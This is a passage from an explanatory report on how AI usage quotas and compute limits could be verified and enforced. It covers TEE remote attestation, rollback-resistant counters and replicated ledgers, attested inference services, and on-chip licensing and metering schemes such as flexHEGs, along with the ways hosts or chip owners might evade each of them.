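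A host that colludes with more customers is more likely to be exposed. If each customer has a 1% chance of reporting the host in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year is 1% with one customer and 95% with 300, by the same formula as for receipts. A regulator could raise these chances by rewarding whoever reports first, or by granting immunity to a customer who hands over the real receipts.

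Rewards for customers do little when an AI developer runs a large training job in its own data center, because the developer is then both customer and host and issues every receipt to itself. A regulator has to look for evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as an electricity supplier's meter readings or a network operator's traffic records.

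## Attesting the software that enforces the limit

Some processors can also supply evidence that their owners cannot easily forge. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip, which the chip uses to sign a statement of which software it has loaded. If the gate runs on such a chip, an outsider can check the program that enforces a limit as well as the records it produces.

### How remote attestation works

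The gate would run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so the host's operating system and administrators cannot read it. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX isolated one program at a time. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), so unmodified AI programs can run inside. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, starting with the H100, can join the protected area over an encrypted connection.

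A host could claim to use a TEE while running everything on an ordinary server. Remote attestation lets an outsider check the claim from a distance. Suppose a customer wants to confirm that a provider runs the approved version of its gate:

1. As the TEE starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, piece by piece. The final hash is called the measurement.
2. The software inside the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key there.
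3. The customer sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the new public key.
5. The customer checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer, and makes sure the manufacturer has revoked none of them.
6. The customer compares the measurement with the approved value, and the nonce with the one from step 3.
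7. If everything matches, the customer opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key from step 2 can read.

The measurement is a hash chain, like the one that protects a log. For three pieces of software it would be

*M* = H(H(H(firmware) ‖ operating system) ‖ gate).

If an administrator adds one line to the gate that exempts a favoured client, *M* changes completely and step 6 fails.

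Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for the outsider: a valid signature, an approved measurement and a fresh nonce. Leaving out any of them allows a different way to cheat. Without the signature, a server with no TEE could make up a report. Without the nonce, a host could save a genuine report, install an altered gate and then replay the saved report. The public key in the report is just as important, because without it a host could forward the customer's challenge to an honest machine and then answer the customer's requests from another.

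GPUs go through a similar procedure. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the protected virtual machine sends a nonce to an NVIDIA GPU, which signs its report with a key created at startup. The verifier checks the certificates and queries NVIDIA's online service for revocations. It then downloads reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware and compares each with the report.

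All of this describes the software at the moment it loaded. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The report therefore doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to manage their servers, can open a command session with full privileges inside a protected virtual machine. An administrator could use that session to change a running gate without changing the measurement from startup.

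ENCLAVEX, the platform that Schambach and colleagues built, addresses this by measuring the application too. A small addition to the operating system, which the startup measurement also covers, hashes the AI program as it runs. A separate service checks the hash against the user's policy before releasing the configuration and decryption keys. The platform also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory.

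Withholding keys can also stop a host from bypassing the gate. A developer that rents machines from a cloud company and wants the company to respect a limit can encrypt the model's weights and release the key only to a TEE whose measurement includes the gate. The cloud company then cannot run the model without the gate. This doesn't work against a developer that hosts its own model, because it already has the weights and can run another copy on a machine that nobody attests.

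### When the limit is in a database

Attesting the gate's code does not detect a changed limit if the limit is stored somewhere else. Suppose the gate looks up each account's cap in a database before every request. On 1 June the database has 50 requests a minute for an account, and on 2 June an administrator changes it to 45. The processor loaded the same code on both days, so the measurement is identical and attestation succeeds. Attestation would also miss a change to the field in an account record that decides whether a customer gets Claude Fable 5.1 or the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1.

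One remedy is to include the rule in the measurement. Bicakci proposes this for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The measurement covers the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the security settings as well as the model and the program. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of the approved hashes and puts the list in a transparency log, so it cannot later claim it approved a different rubric. A provider could treat a table of usage limits the same way.

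This would suit limits that apply to a whole subscription plan and change a few times a year. It is much less practical for individual accounts, since each change produces a new measurement and may require a restart. A provider that changes the limit on each of 100,000 accounts once a year would need about 274 new approved measurements a day. Bicakci also warns of a conflict of interest if the agency that runs the system maintains the list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to keep it.

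Alternatively, the provider can leave the limits outside the measurement and program the gate to accept only signed and logged changes. The measured code would contain the public key of whoever may approve changes, and would apply a new limit only if three conditions hold:

- the approver's signature on the change is valid;
- the change has the next version number for that account;
- the log has confirmed that it contains the change.

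An administrator then cannot change a limit by editing the database, because the gate rejects unsigned values. How much protection this gives depends on who holds the approval key. If a regulator holds it, the host cannot raise a legal quota. If the provider holds it, the provider can still cut a subscriber's limit, but must leave a dated entry that the subscriber can read.

A gate depends on other information from outside the TEE. A monthly quota requires a date, and if the gate gets the date from the host, the host can set the clock to 1 July on 20 June and reset everyone's usage to zero. Bicakci's design gets its timestamps from an independent authority, which would prevent this. The gate must also match each request to the right account. If the host can split one organization's requests between two accounts, that organization gets two quotas, even though the gate enforces each one correctly.

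### A rollback from 900 to 200

Even an attested gate with a signed limit can undercount usage, because it has to reload its counter from storage after a restart. Suppose a user has a quota of 1,000 units a month. The gate saves the counter to the host's disk, encrypted and signed with a key that exists only inside the TEE. On the 10th, the counter is at 200, and the host copies the file. On the 25th, the counter is at 900. The host shuts the gate down, replaces the new file with the old one and starts the gate again.

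The gate decrypts the old file, finds a valid signature and continues from 200. The user now has 800 units left instead of 100, a gain of 700, and can use 1,700 units by the end of the month. The host can repeat the trick each time the counter reaches 900. After *n* restorations, the user's total is

1,000 + 700 × *n*.

Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the host never needs to read or change the file. The gate's measurement also stays the same. The host could instead start two copies of the gate from the file saved on the 10th, and each would allow 800 units without counting the other's usage.

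A rollback can also hurt customers. If a provider raises a limit from 100 to 125 and the host restores the older signed rule, the customer is back to 100 and the rule's signature is still valid. The gate's version numbers don't help if the host can also roll back the gate's record of the latest version.

Privacy-focused systems can often avoid the rollback problem by storing nothing. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues assume that an attacker can roll back a virtual machine, so they give each user session a fresh one with empty memory and no permanent storage. This protects prompts well, but a usage cap needs a lasting record, which this design eliminates.

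### Hardware counters that only go up

A hardware monotonic counter is a number in a chip that software can increase but never decrease. The gate raises it before each save and writes the new value into the file. Suppose the file from the 10th contains "hardware counter 17, usage 200", and the file from the 25th contains "hardware counter 42, usage 900". If the host then restores the older file, the gate reads 42 from the chip but 17 from the file, and refuses to start.

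The chip has to store the number in memory that keeps its contents without power, and this kind of memory is slow to write and eventually wears out. For example, if each increase takes a tenth of a second, the gate can handle at most ten calls a second. If the memory lasts for a million writes, a gate working at that speed would wear it out in about 28 hours.

The gate can reduce the number of writes by reserving usage in blocks. With blocks of 50 units, a monthly quota of 1,000 units takes 20 increases. The gate records all 50 units as used before the user starts on a block, so if the machine crashes after 10, the gate has to resume from the end of the block and the user loses the other 40. Smaller blocks waste less after a crash but wear the chip out sooner.

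A crash can also happen after the gate raises the hardware counter but before it saves the file. The newest file then appears out of date, and the gate locks out an honest host. Any recovery procedure has to be safe against a host that causes the crash on purpose. A hardware counter also belongs to one machine, so a provider that runs its gate on hundreds of servers needs a way to share the count between them.

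### Replicated ledgers

Replicated ledgers such as the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) and Nimble keep the latest state in the TEEs of several machines, as Shiina and colleagues explain. A new machine receives the protected state and keys only after it and the existing machines have attested each other, and an update becomes final only when enough machines have agreed on it. If the host restores a gate to its saved count of 200, the gate reads the current count of 900 from the ledger.

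With three machines, a majority is two, so the ledger keeps working if one fails. If two fail, it cannot accept new entries, and a gate that must record every call has to refuse all calls. The ledger therefore requires the provider to run extra machines, adds a short wait to each update and creates a new way for the service to go down.

Shiina and colleagues measured some of this overhead on a CCF ledger running on three small machines in Microsoft's cloud. Throughput levelled off at about 880 entries a second. When 64 programs wrote at once, 95% of entries finished within 153 milliseconds, and this rose to 399 milliseconds with 256 programs. Throughput hardly changed, so the extra programs mostly added waiting time.

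A service that handles 8,800 calls a second and records one entry per call would need ten such ledgers. It could divide the calls among them by customer, because one customer's count doesn't affect another's. Shiina and colleagues suggest this for their system, with a separate ledger for each client organization.

CCF's default settings would be risky for a quota. It normally acknowledges a write before the other machines have accepted it, and an ordinary read can return an outdated value. If the true count is 990 but two gates both read 900, each could admit a job of 100 units. Shiina and colleagues changed both behaviours in their system, so that a write returns only when it is final and a read includes everything recorded before it began. A gate would also have to check and update the count in a single operation, or two gates could read the same remaining allowance and both use it.

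### How CORDE could carry limit records

CORDE (November 2026), the system that logs disclosures of users' data, follows a principle that Shiina and colleagues call "confine or declare". Before an AI agent can send private data out of its TEE, for example in a web search, CORDE must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a ledger. The AI service and the ledger run in separate TEEs.

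CORDE does not cover usage limits, so the right-hand column of this table is an inference about how its rules could apply to them.

| CORDE's rule for private data | Possible rule for a limit |
|---|---|
| Record the disclosure, wait until the ledger confirms it, then send the data | Record the charge or the new limit, wait for confirmation, then run the call or apply the limit |
| The ledger creates its own key pair and keeps it; the public key identifies the log | Customers and regulators recognise the limit log by its public key |
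| Each AI service can write to only one ledger, and tells users which | The gate cannot write to one log while the provider shows readers another |
| A successful read returns all of a user's records up to a signed final number | A reader who receives entries 1 to 412, with 412 as the signed final number, knows that none is missing |

To read the log, the user sends a nonce, and the ledger signs it together with the user's identity and the number of the latest entry. An intermediary can still block the answer, but the user can detect whether it has removed recent entries or replayed an old answer.

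Recording a charge before a call is harder than recording a disclosure, because nobody knows in advance how many tokens the model will write. The gate could reserve the maximum and correct it afterwards. If a user allows up to 4,000 output tokens and the model writes 1,150, the log would have one entry for 4,000 and another returning 2,850. A user near the end of a quota might have to request a shorter answer, even if the model would have stopped within the remaining quota.

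CORDE also relies on users to inspect their own records. That makes sense for private data, since a leak harms the user. But a customer under a legal quota may gain from a false record, so the regulator would need a separate right to read the totals and every rule change in a limit log.

Recording added very little time in the tests. Shiina and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on an NVIDIA H100 through 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without CORDE's records and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. Tasks averaged about 18.5 tool calls, and each record took 43 milliseconds.

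The percentage is small because the model spent more than two minutes computing for each task. For a short reply that takes half a second, the same 43 milliseconds would add almost 9%. The comparison system also ran in a TEE, so the 0.44% doesn't include the TEE's own overhead.

Shiina and colleagues also checked 13,402 tool requests seen on the receiving side against the records, and all of them matched. When they deliberately made the ledger fail, the service sent nothing out. A limit could be tested similarly by disconnecting the ledger and checking that the gate refuses calls. The tests in the paper are evidence that the implementation works, but Shiina and colleagues don't present them as a formal proof of security.

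CORDE's guarantees depend on several assumptions. The processor and its firmware must work as the manufacturer claims, and the operator must be unable to copy or roll back the ledger's protected memory. Physical attacks on the chip can break these assumptions. A competent person must have reviewed the code, including large components such as vLLM, the program that runs the model. The login system must identify users correctly. Shiina and colleagues also assume that a provider won't cheat if doing so would show users an error, even though users may not be able to tell an attack from an ordinary crash.

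This last assumption is weaker for limits. If so many ledger machines crash that the remaining ones cannot agree on the state, CORDE starts a new ledger with a new key, and users can no longer read the old records. A host could therefore reset a quota's count to zero by deliberately crashing the machines. Everyone would see the new key, but the host could blame a power failure. It would be safer to keep the gate closed until the regulator approves a starting count for the new ledger.

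### Finding out what a measurement stands for

A measurement is a short hash, and nobody can work out from it what the software does. A customer who compares a server's measurement with a value on the provider's website learns only that the server runs the software the provider intended. To learn what that software does, somebody has to examine it.

Schnabl and colleagues publish the base image of their protected environment, the scripts that build it and the hashes of its contents. An outsider can read the code, run the scripts, hash the result and compare that hash with the measurement in a live server's attestation report. This works only if the build is reproducible. If a build tool writes the current time into the image, for example, the same source code will give a different hash with each build.

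They compare this openness with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the software images its servers run and lists their measurements in a public transparency log. A user's device will send a request only to a server that can attest that it is running a listed image. If Apple wanted to run a special image for one user, it would have to list that image where researchers could see it. Shiina and colleagues suggest using such a log to publish the approved measurements for CORDE.

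Someone inspecting the image of a usage gate could check where it reads the limit, whether administrators can override it, which accounts are exempt, how it weights cached tokens, and whether it records usage before or after each call. Attestation alone doesn't reveal any of this. If a bug makes the gate count every cached token twice, the buggy version will still have a valid measurement and pass attestation.

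Software can do part of the inspection. CORDE includes a checker that traces whether the agent's code could write private data without recording it. The checker examined 41,622 program statements, including code from outside libraries, in under eight minutes. A similar tool could search a gate for any path that runs the model without increasing the counter, though reviewers would still have to examine the components that the tool does not check.

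Each update to the gate produces a new measurement that needs its own review, so weekly updates require 52 reviews a year. If customers accept every measurement that the provider signs, they are trusting the provider again. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists software updates among their difficulties in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Providers may also refuse to publish code that detects abuse, in which case customers would have to rely on an auditor who has seen it.

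### What running in a TEE costs

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to GPUs. A small Llama model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Protected enclave on a CPU | $5.80 |
| Ordinary CPU with the same number of cores | $2.61 |
| Ordinary GPU | $0.12 |

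The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU. The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary CPU's cost. Based on the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Newer GPUs with built-in protection greatly reduce the slowdown, although estimates differ. Schambach and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H200. Protection reduced throughput by 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time, and by 35% when it handled 64. NVIDIA claims that its later Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of their normal performance with protection on, but this is a best-case figure from a company with an interest in the result. Both findings fit NVIDIA's explanation that protection adds a delay each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, which affects small pieces most. A small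 model answering one short request is therefore close to the worst case.

A provider could avoid most of this overhead by putting only the gate and the counter in a TEE, since comparing two numbers doesn't need a GPU. Customers could then verify how the gate applies the limit, but the model would run outside the TEE, where the host could send it requests that bypass the gate.

### Which services offer attested inference

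Ansari reviewed the documentation of AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI and found that none offered attested inference through its API. Google and AWS already sold TEEs to customers who wanted to run their own software, and NVIDIA already sold protected GPUs. Ansari concluded that the large providers were held back by product decisions rather than missing technology, and he thought they could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years.

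OpenAI has since moved faster, presenting a service called Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun testing it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that customers' prompts and answers stay encrypted while OpenAI processes them in "attested confidential environments". OpenAI's product page describes the service as an alpha version and gives no price. OpenAI has not announced a date for a wider launch, and the Chinese technology site ITHome noted that the company had not disclosed the technical design.

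The companion service, Private Safety Processing, checks requests for abuse without giving OpenAI's staff access to their content. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* presents it as a way to protect customers' financial records, health data and research. Neither service is meant to prove that a usage limit has not been altered.

Anthropic published research on confidential inference in June 2025, but Ansari found no such feature in its API documentation a year later. Anthropic's newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which were in beta testing in November 2026, keep customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys and send them any warnings from automatic monitoring. The safeguards give customers control over their stored data but do not prove which software runs the model or counts the tokens.

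In 2024, Microsoft announced an attested service on Azure, which was not among Ansari's four providers. According to Bicakci, the service's published policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Apple, Google and Meta run private AI clouds in production, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post warns that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor abuse.

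Several smaller companies sell attested access to AI models. 0G (2026) runs models such as GLM-5 on protected Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. It signs every answer with a key created inside the TEE, and users can download an attestation report that ties the key to the hardware. Chutes' *private ai inference verifiable confidential llm serving* describes a similar combination of hardware, along with a measured startup process and a rule that admits only signed software images. Confer, a chat service from the creator of the messaging app Signal, was in a trial phase in January 2026. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews, all of Confer's software is open source, and users can verify cryptographically that the service is running it.

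None of these companies is known to attest its quota or tier logic. They sell privacy, so they attest the parts of the system that handle prompts and answers. Ordinary servers in front of the TEE may well handle account records, billing and rate limits, and an administrator can change these there without affecting any measurement.

Phala's service probably comes closest to what verifying a limit would need. Phala's *Private Inference* explains that the customer's own program sends a fresh nonce to the gateway, the server that receives all requests, and checks Intel's signature locally. The customer can also specify in advance which configuration hashes to accept, and gets a signed receipt for each call. If Phala kept its usage limits in that configuration, a changed limit would produce a hash that the customer's program rejects. If the gateway read its limits from a database instead, the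 hash would stay the same when a limit changed. A customer could find out which is the case by asking Phala to change the account's limit and then attesting the gateway again.

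## Limits built into AI chips

Attested software can enforce a limit only on the machines that run it, and a developer that owns its machines can use others that don't. Several proposals would therefore build the limit into the AI chip, which would slow down or stop after a permitted amount of computation. The limit would then apply whatever software the owner ran on the chip.

### License, meter and throttle

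O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a scheme called offline licensing. The license is a short signed file that permits a certain amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the computation, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. (These licenses are unrelated to the export licenses that governments issue for chips.)

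One cycle might go like this:

1. The owner of chip 4711 asks the license provider, perhaps a regulator, for 10²¹ FLOP.
2. If the provider agrees, it writes a file with the chip's number, a license number (say 18) and the allowance, and signs the file with its private key.
3. The owner loads the file, and the chip checks the signature against the provider's public key. The manufacturer has put that key in memory that nobody can rewrite.
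4. The chip checks that the file names chip 4711 and that its last license had a lower number than 18. It then stores the 18 and sets the meter to 10²¹.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works.
6. The owner requests license 19 before the meter reaches zero. If no new license arrives in time, the chip throttles itself.

The chip can do its part without an internet connection, because the owner can carry the file to it by hand.

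An owner cannot forge a license without the provider's private key, or use a copy of another chip's license on chip 4712, because that chip has its own permanent number. The rising license numbers prevent reuse. O'Gara and colleagues write that the chip could reject any license with a lower number than its latest one. It would also have to reject an equal number, or the owner could load license 18 repeatedly.

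The chip must also retain the license number and the remaining allowance when it loses power. Otherwise, an owner could restore the full allowance by switching the chip off and on. This is another rollback problem, and deducting the allowance in blocks before use would help here too. Alternatively, the chip can send a nonce with each request and accept only a license that repeats it. An old license then fails even if the chip has lost its stored data, but the owner can no longer collect licenses in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by the researcher James Petrie with circuits that generate nonces.

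Ansari reports a scheme from the research organization RAND that slows a chip to 1% of its performance when its license expires, rather than switching it off. 10,000 expired chips could still do the work of 100 licensed ones. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential logic. A block without a valid license introduces faults that make the chip useless. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. An attacker would presumably have to defeat many of these blocks, though Ansari points out that they are exposed across the chip, with no single barrier protecting them.

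### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold licenses of this kind through Intel On Demand, which let customers unlock certain functions of a chip. Both O'Gara et al. and Ansari cite the product as a precedent. Their accounts rely on publications from 2024, so they are evidence only that Intel sold such licenses then.

Intel On Demand is a good precedent for a chip that checks for permission before it performs a function. It is a weaker precedent for a compute quota, because unlocking a function doesn't require counting its use. The incentive to attack it was also much smaller, since breaking it would have saved someone the price of a feature. A state that secretly broke a compute quota could gain an economic or military advantage.

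### What a meter can count

No single quantity on a chip corresponds exactly to useful AI computation. O'Gara and colleagues list the main candidates, and the last column of this table gives a likely weakness of each.

| Quantity | Relation to AI computation | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Limits the work, if the chip's top speed is known | An idle chip uses up its license as fast as a busy one |
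| Clock cycles | Rough measure of how much the chip has run | The work done in each cycle varies |
| Energy | A busy chip draws more power | Newer chips and less precise arithmetic do more work per joule |
| Arithmetic operations | Closest to the FLOP totals in regulations | A meter for floating-point operations misses integer arithmetic |
| Memory traffic | Tracks the movement of weights and training data | A program can reuse data on the chip to reduce the traffic |
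| Network traffic | Indicates work spread over many chips | A job that fits on one chip leaves little trace |

Petrie favours clock cycles if the meter can count only one thing, because they are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. But the number of operations per cycle depends on utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Suppose a provider issues enough cycles for 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilization. A developer that raises utilization to 60% gets 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP from the same license. If the provider assumes 100% utilization to be safe, an honest developer at 40% has to renew after 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

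Counting several quantities makes cheating harder, because an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory access, network traffic and power. But these counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware (the low-level software that operates a device), so a determined owner might be able to alter them.

None of these meters can show what a computation was for. A climate simulation uses up a license for arithmetic operations just as a language model does, and training a model counts the same as running it for customers. If a quota is meant to cover only training, somebody has to classify the work as well as measure it.

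### One chip for 29 days, or ten thousand

Consider a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that runs at 40% utilization. A license for 10²¹ FLOP lasts

10²¹ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. A single chip would take almost 800 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Ten thousand chips with a license each reach it in 29 days, and every one of them has stayed within its limit.

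Caps on individual chips don't limit a cluster's total compute unless the provider sets the licenses for all the chips together. If an organization has a quota of 10²⁵ FLOP and 25,000 chips, the licenses for that period must average no more than 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per chip, which is less than 12 days of work. The provider also has to know who owns each chip, because a developer could otherwise get two quotas by registering half its chips under a subsidiary.

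Even joint licenses limit only how much computation an organization uses in a period, not how much goes into one model. A developer can stop a training run when its licenses expire, save the weights and continue under the next licenses. After four periods at 10²⁵ FLOP each, the model has been trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer never exceeded its quota. Limiting a model's total computation requires a record of the work done on it that carries over from one period, and one set of chips, to the next.

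### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are partly meant to provide such records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes them for use between rival companies or states. Each AI chip would share a protective enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world. It could inspect and encrypt the data and instructions going in and out, and sign statements about the chip's work. Any attempt to open the enclosure would make the device erase its signing key and could also disable the chip permanently.

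The developer can use the guarantee processor just to produce evidence, such as a certificate that a training run stayed below a certain compute total. The developer can also load signed rules for the processor to enforce, such as a rule that training runs above some number of FLOP must include particular safety features. Depending on the configuration, either the chip's owner alone or a quorum of states could change these rules. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor could stop the chip if its owner fails to install an update every three months, so that nobody can keep running it under outdated rules.

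The guarantee processor needs good information about the chip it supervises. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares five sources of this information: the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. If the guarantee processor used only the performance counters, its checks would depend on the supervised chip reporting its own activity accurately.

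Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an "interlock", in which all data to and from the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor. The network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster, would be a convenient place for the interlock. The controller already handles traffic between servers and can read the accelerator's memory, and companies other than the chip's designer can make it. Amazon, for instance, uses its own in systems built around Nvidia's chips.

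An interlock also allows spot checks of the computation itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor fast enough to redo the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the total. If the processor picked a different unit each time, the chip could not be set up to give correct results only where they would be checked.

### Adding up many chips without counting twice

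Large training runs use thousands of chips that repeatedly exchange results. If each chip keeps a running total of the work that went into its copy of the model, adding up those totals can count the same work several times. Suppose chips A and B do 3 and 5 units of work and exchange results, so each now holds a model that took 8 units to produce. A then does 2 more units and B does 4 more. Their running totals, 10 and 12, add up to 22 instead of the 14 units the chips actually did, because the first 8 units are counted twice.

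Petrie and colleagues want guarantee processors to authenticate each other and combine their detailed records into one claim about the whole run. A simplified scheme shows how this can avoid double counting. Each processor signs a separate entry for every stretch of work, with the chip's number, an entry number and the amount. When chips exchange results, they also exchange the entries behind them:

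| Chip | Entries after the second round | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1: 3, B1: 5, A2: 2 | 10 |
| B | A1: 3, B1: 5, B2: 4 | 12 |
| Both, with each entry counted once | A1: 3, B1: 5, A2: 2, B2: 4 | 14 |

The auditing software combines the lists, removes repeated entries and is left with 14. With one entry per chip per hour, a 29-day run on 10,000 chips would produce about 7 million entries, which a computer can handle.

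The correct total also depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a developer uses 6 units of compute to train a base model, then trains two variants from it with 1 and 2 more units. A limit on each model should count the base model's 6 units toward both variants, for totals of 7 and 8, but a quota for the developer should count them only once, for a total of 9.

As with other logs, numbering the entries does not reveal work that was never logged. A chip without a guarantee processor would log nothing, but its results could still improve the model. The guarantee processors would therefore have to reject results from any device that cannot authenticate itself. The developer could still use an unmetered chip on its own, but could not easily add its work to the metered run.

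The final claim can leave out most of the detail. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a certificate that a model took less than a given total number of FLOP to train. It doesn't include the exact figure or any information about the training method. This matters to companies and states that would accept a limit but don't want to show rivals how they train their models.

### Firmware now or hardware later

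How soon such limits could work depends on which part of the machine has to change. Petrie and Aarne compare four options:

| Change | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Among the shortest | The owner can run other software instead |
| New firmware for existing chips | Among the shortest, with the manufacturer's help | A skilled attacker with physical access can load different firmware |
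| Extra or replacement components for existing chips | Shorter than for new chips | An attacker may be able to separate them from the accelerator |
| Hardware built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years until it displaces older chips in frontier development | Older chips remain unmetered |

Firmware could make an existing chip stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its permission to run. Chips with secure boot run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so an owner cannot simply install a version without the limit. But an attacker can disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. If the chip is not protected against this, the check may wrongly succeed and the chip will run the attacker's firmware.

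Designing a hardware change and putting it into all leading chips might take 1 to 4 years. Newer chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the older generation irrelevant to frontier development, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. Ansari cites 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for wide deployment, a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both count from when manufacturers begin serious work.

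The FlexHEG proposal, published in April 2025, called for the hardware to be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centers planned up to 2030. Even if manufacturers had started that month, chips with the hardware built in would not have replaced older chips before the end of 2028. This explains the interest in network cards and other parts that data centers can replace sooner.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing research and development and cites an assessment that no functional prototype exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements. These statements can both be true, because securely counting a chip's operations or enforcing a license requires much more than measuring its power.

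Views on readiness differ mostly because they assume different attackers. Ansari would use existing performance counters to regulate cooperative companies domestically, and enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between states. Petrie and Aarne similarly think that weaker, software-based checks may be enough domestically, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat them. A government could therefore introduce a firmware limit for domestic companies fairly soon, but it would be unwise to rely on it against a rival state that has the chips in its own laboratories.

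### Control, outages and stolen keys

Whoever issues the licenses can switch off other people's chips. Ansari considers this a political problem more than a technical one, since many states would refuse to give a foreign government such power over their computing. Petrie and colleagues reply that several states could share control, so that no state could change the rules alone. They also list baseline rules that would protect some uses, including a class of workloads whose permission could never be revoked. Ansari regards shared cryptographic control as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or settled who would sign and what would happen if a signer did not respond.

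A license provider can also fail by accident. If 10,000 chips have 29-day licenses with evenly spread expiry dates, an outage would stop about 350 chips on the first day, which could interrupt a training run that needs all of them. Early renewal would give the owner a reserve, and longer licenses would make outages less harmful, but both would also leave a rule-breaker with more permitted computation after the provider refused to renew. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a license should be. If any three of five authorities could issue a license, licenses could still be issued with two authorities offline. Two dishonest authorities could neither issue a license on their own nor block one, but three could do either.

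Someone might also steal the provider's private key, and could then sign licenses for every chip that trusts it. If the matching public key is in memory that nobody can rewrite, the manufacturer cannot replace it on chips already sold. Requiring signatures from several separate keys would reduce this risk. A master key that can approve replacements would also help, but it would become the most valuable target.

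Critics also worry that any mechanism able to stop a chip gives hackers a new way to sabotage it. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, and publishing the design for outsiders to inspect. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would make each decision by majority vote. This would prevent one compromised processor from shutting down the chip, which it could do if all three had to agree before the chip could run. It would not protect against two compromised processors.

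Finally, the records could reveal too much. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with extensive access to information about chips could interfere with legitimate business or personal freedom. A certificate confirming only that the total is below the limit would reveal much less than a detailed log, provided the regulator has no right to demand the log as well.

### Splitting a job across chips and clusters

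Some proposals would limit how many chips can work together instead of how much each one computes. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a fixed set, chips have fast connections only to the other chips in a preassembled group. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of the others and exchanges data with no more than a permitted number. If the limit is 1,000 chips, a group running at the earlier rate per chip can do 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, a tenth of what the cluster of 10,000 can do in that time.

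A developer could get around this by splitting one training run across ten groups. In data-parallel training, each group works on different training examples and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average these changes and continue from the same updated model. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker might need to compromise only a few devices to pass the averages between groups. The other chips would stay within their limits. Data could also take a slower route through the servers' ordinary processors instead of the direct links between AI chips.

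Splitting up training is getting easier because newer methods exchange data less often. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the largest ones, but the result suggests that limits on connection speed will become less effective.

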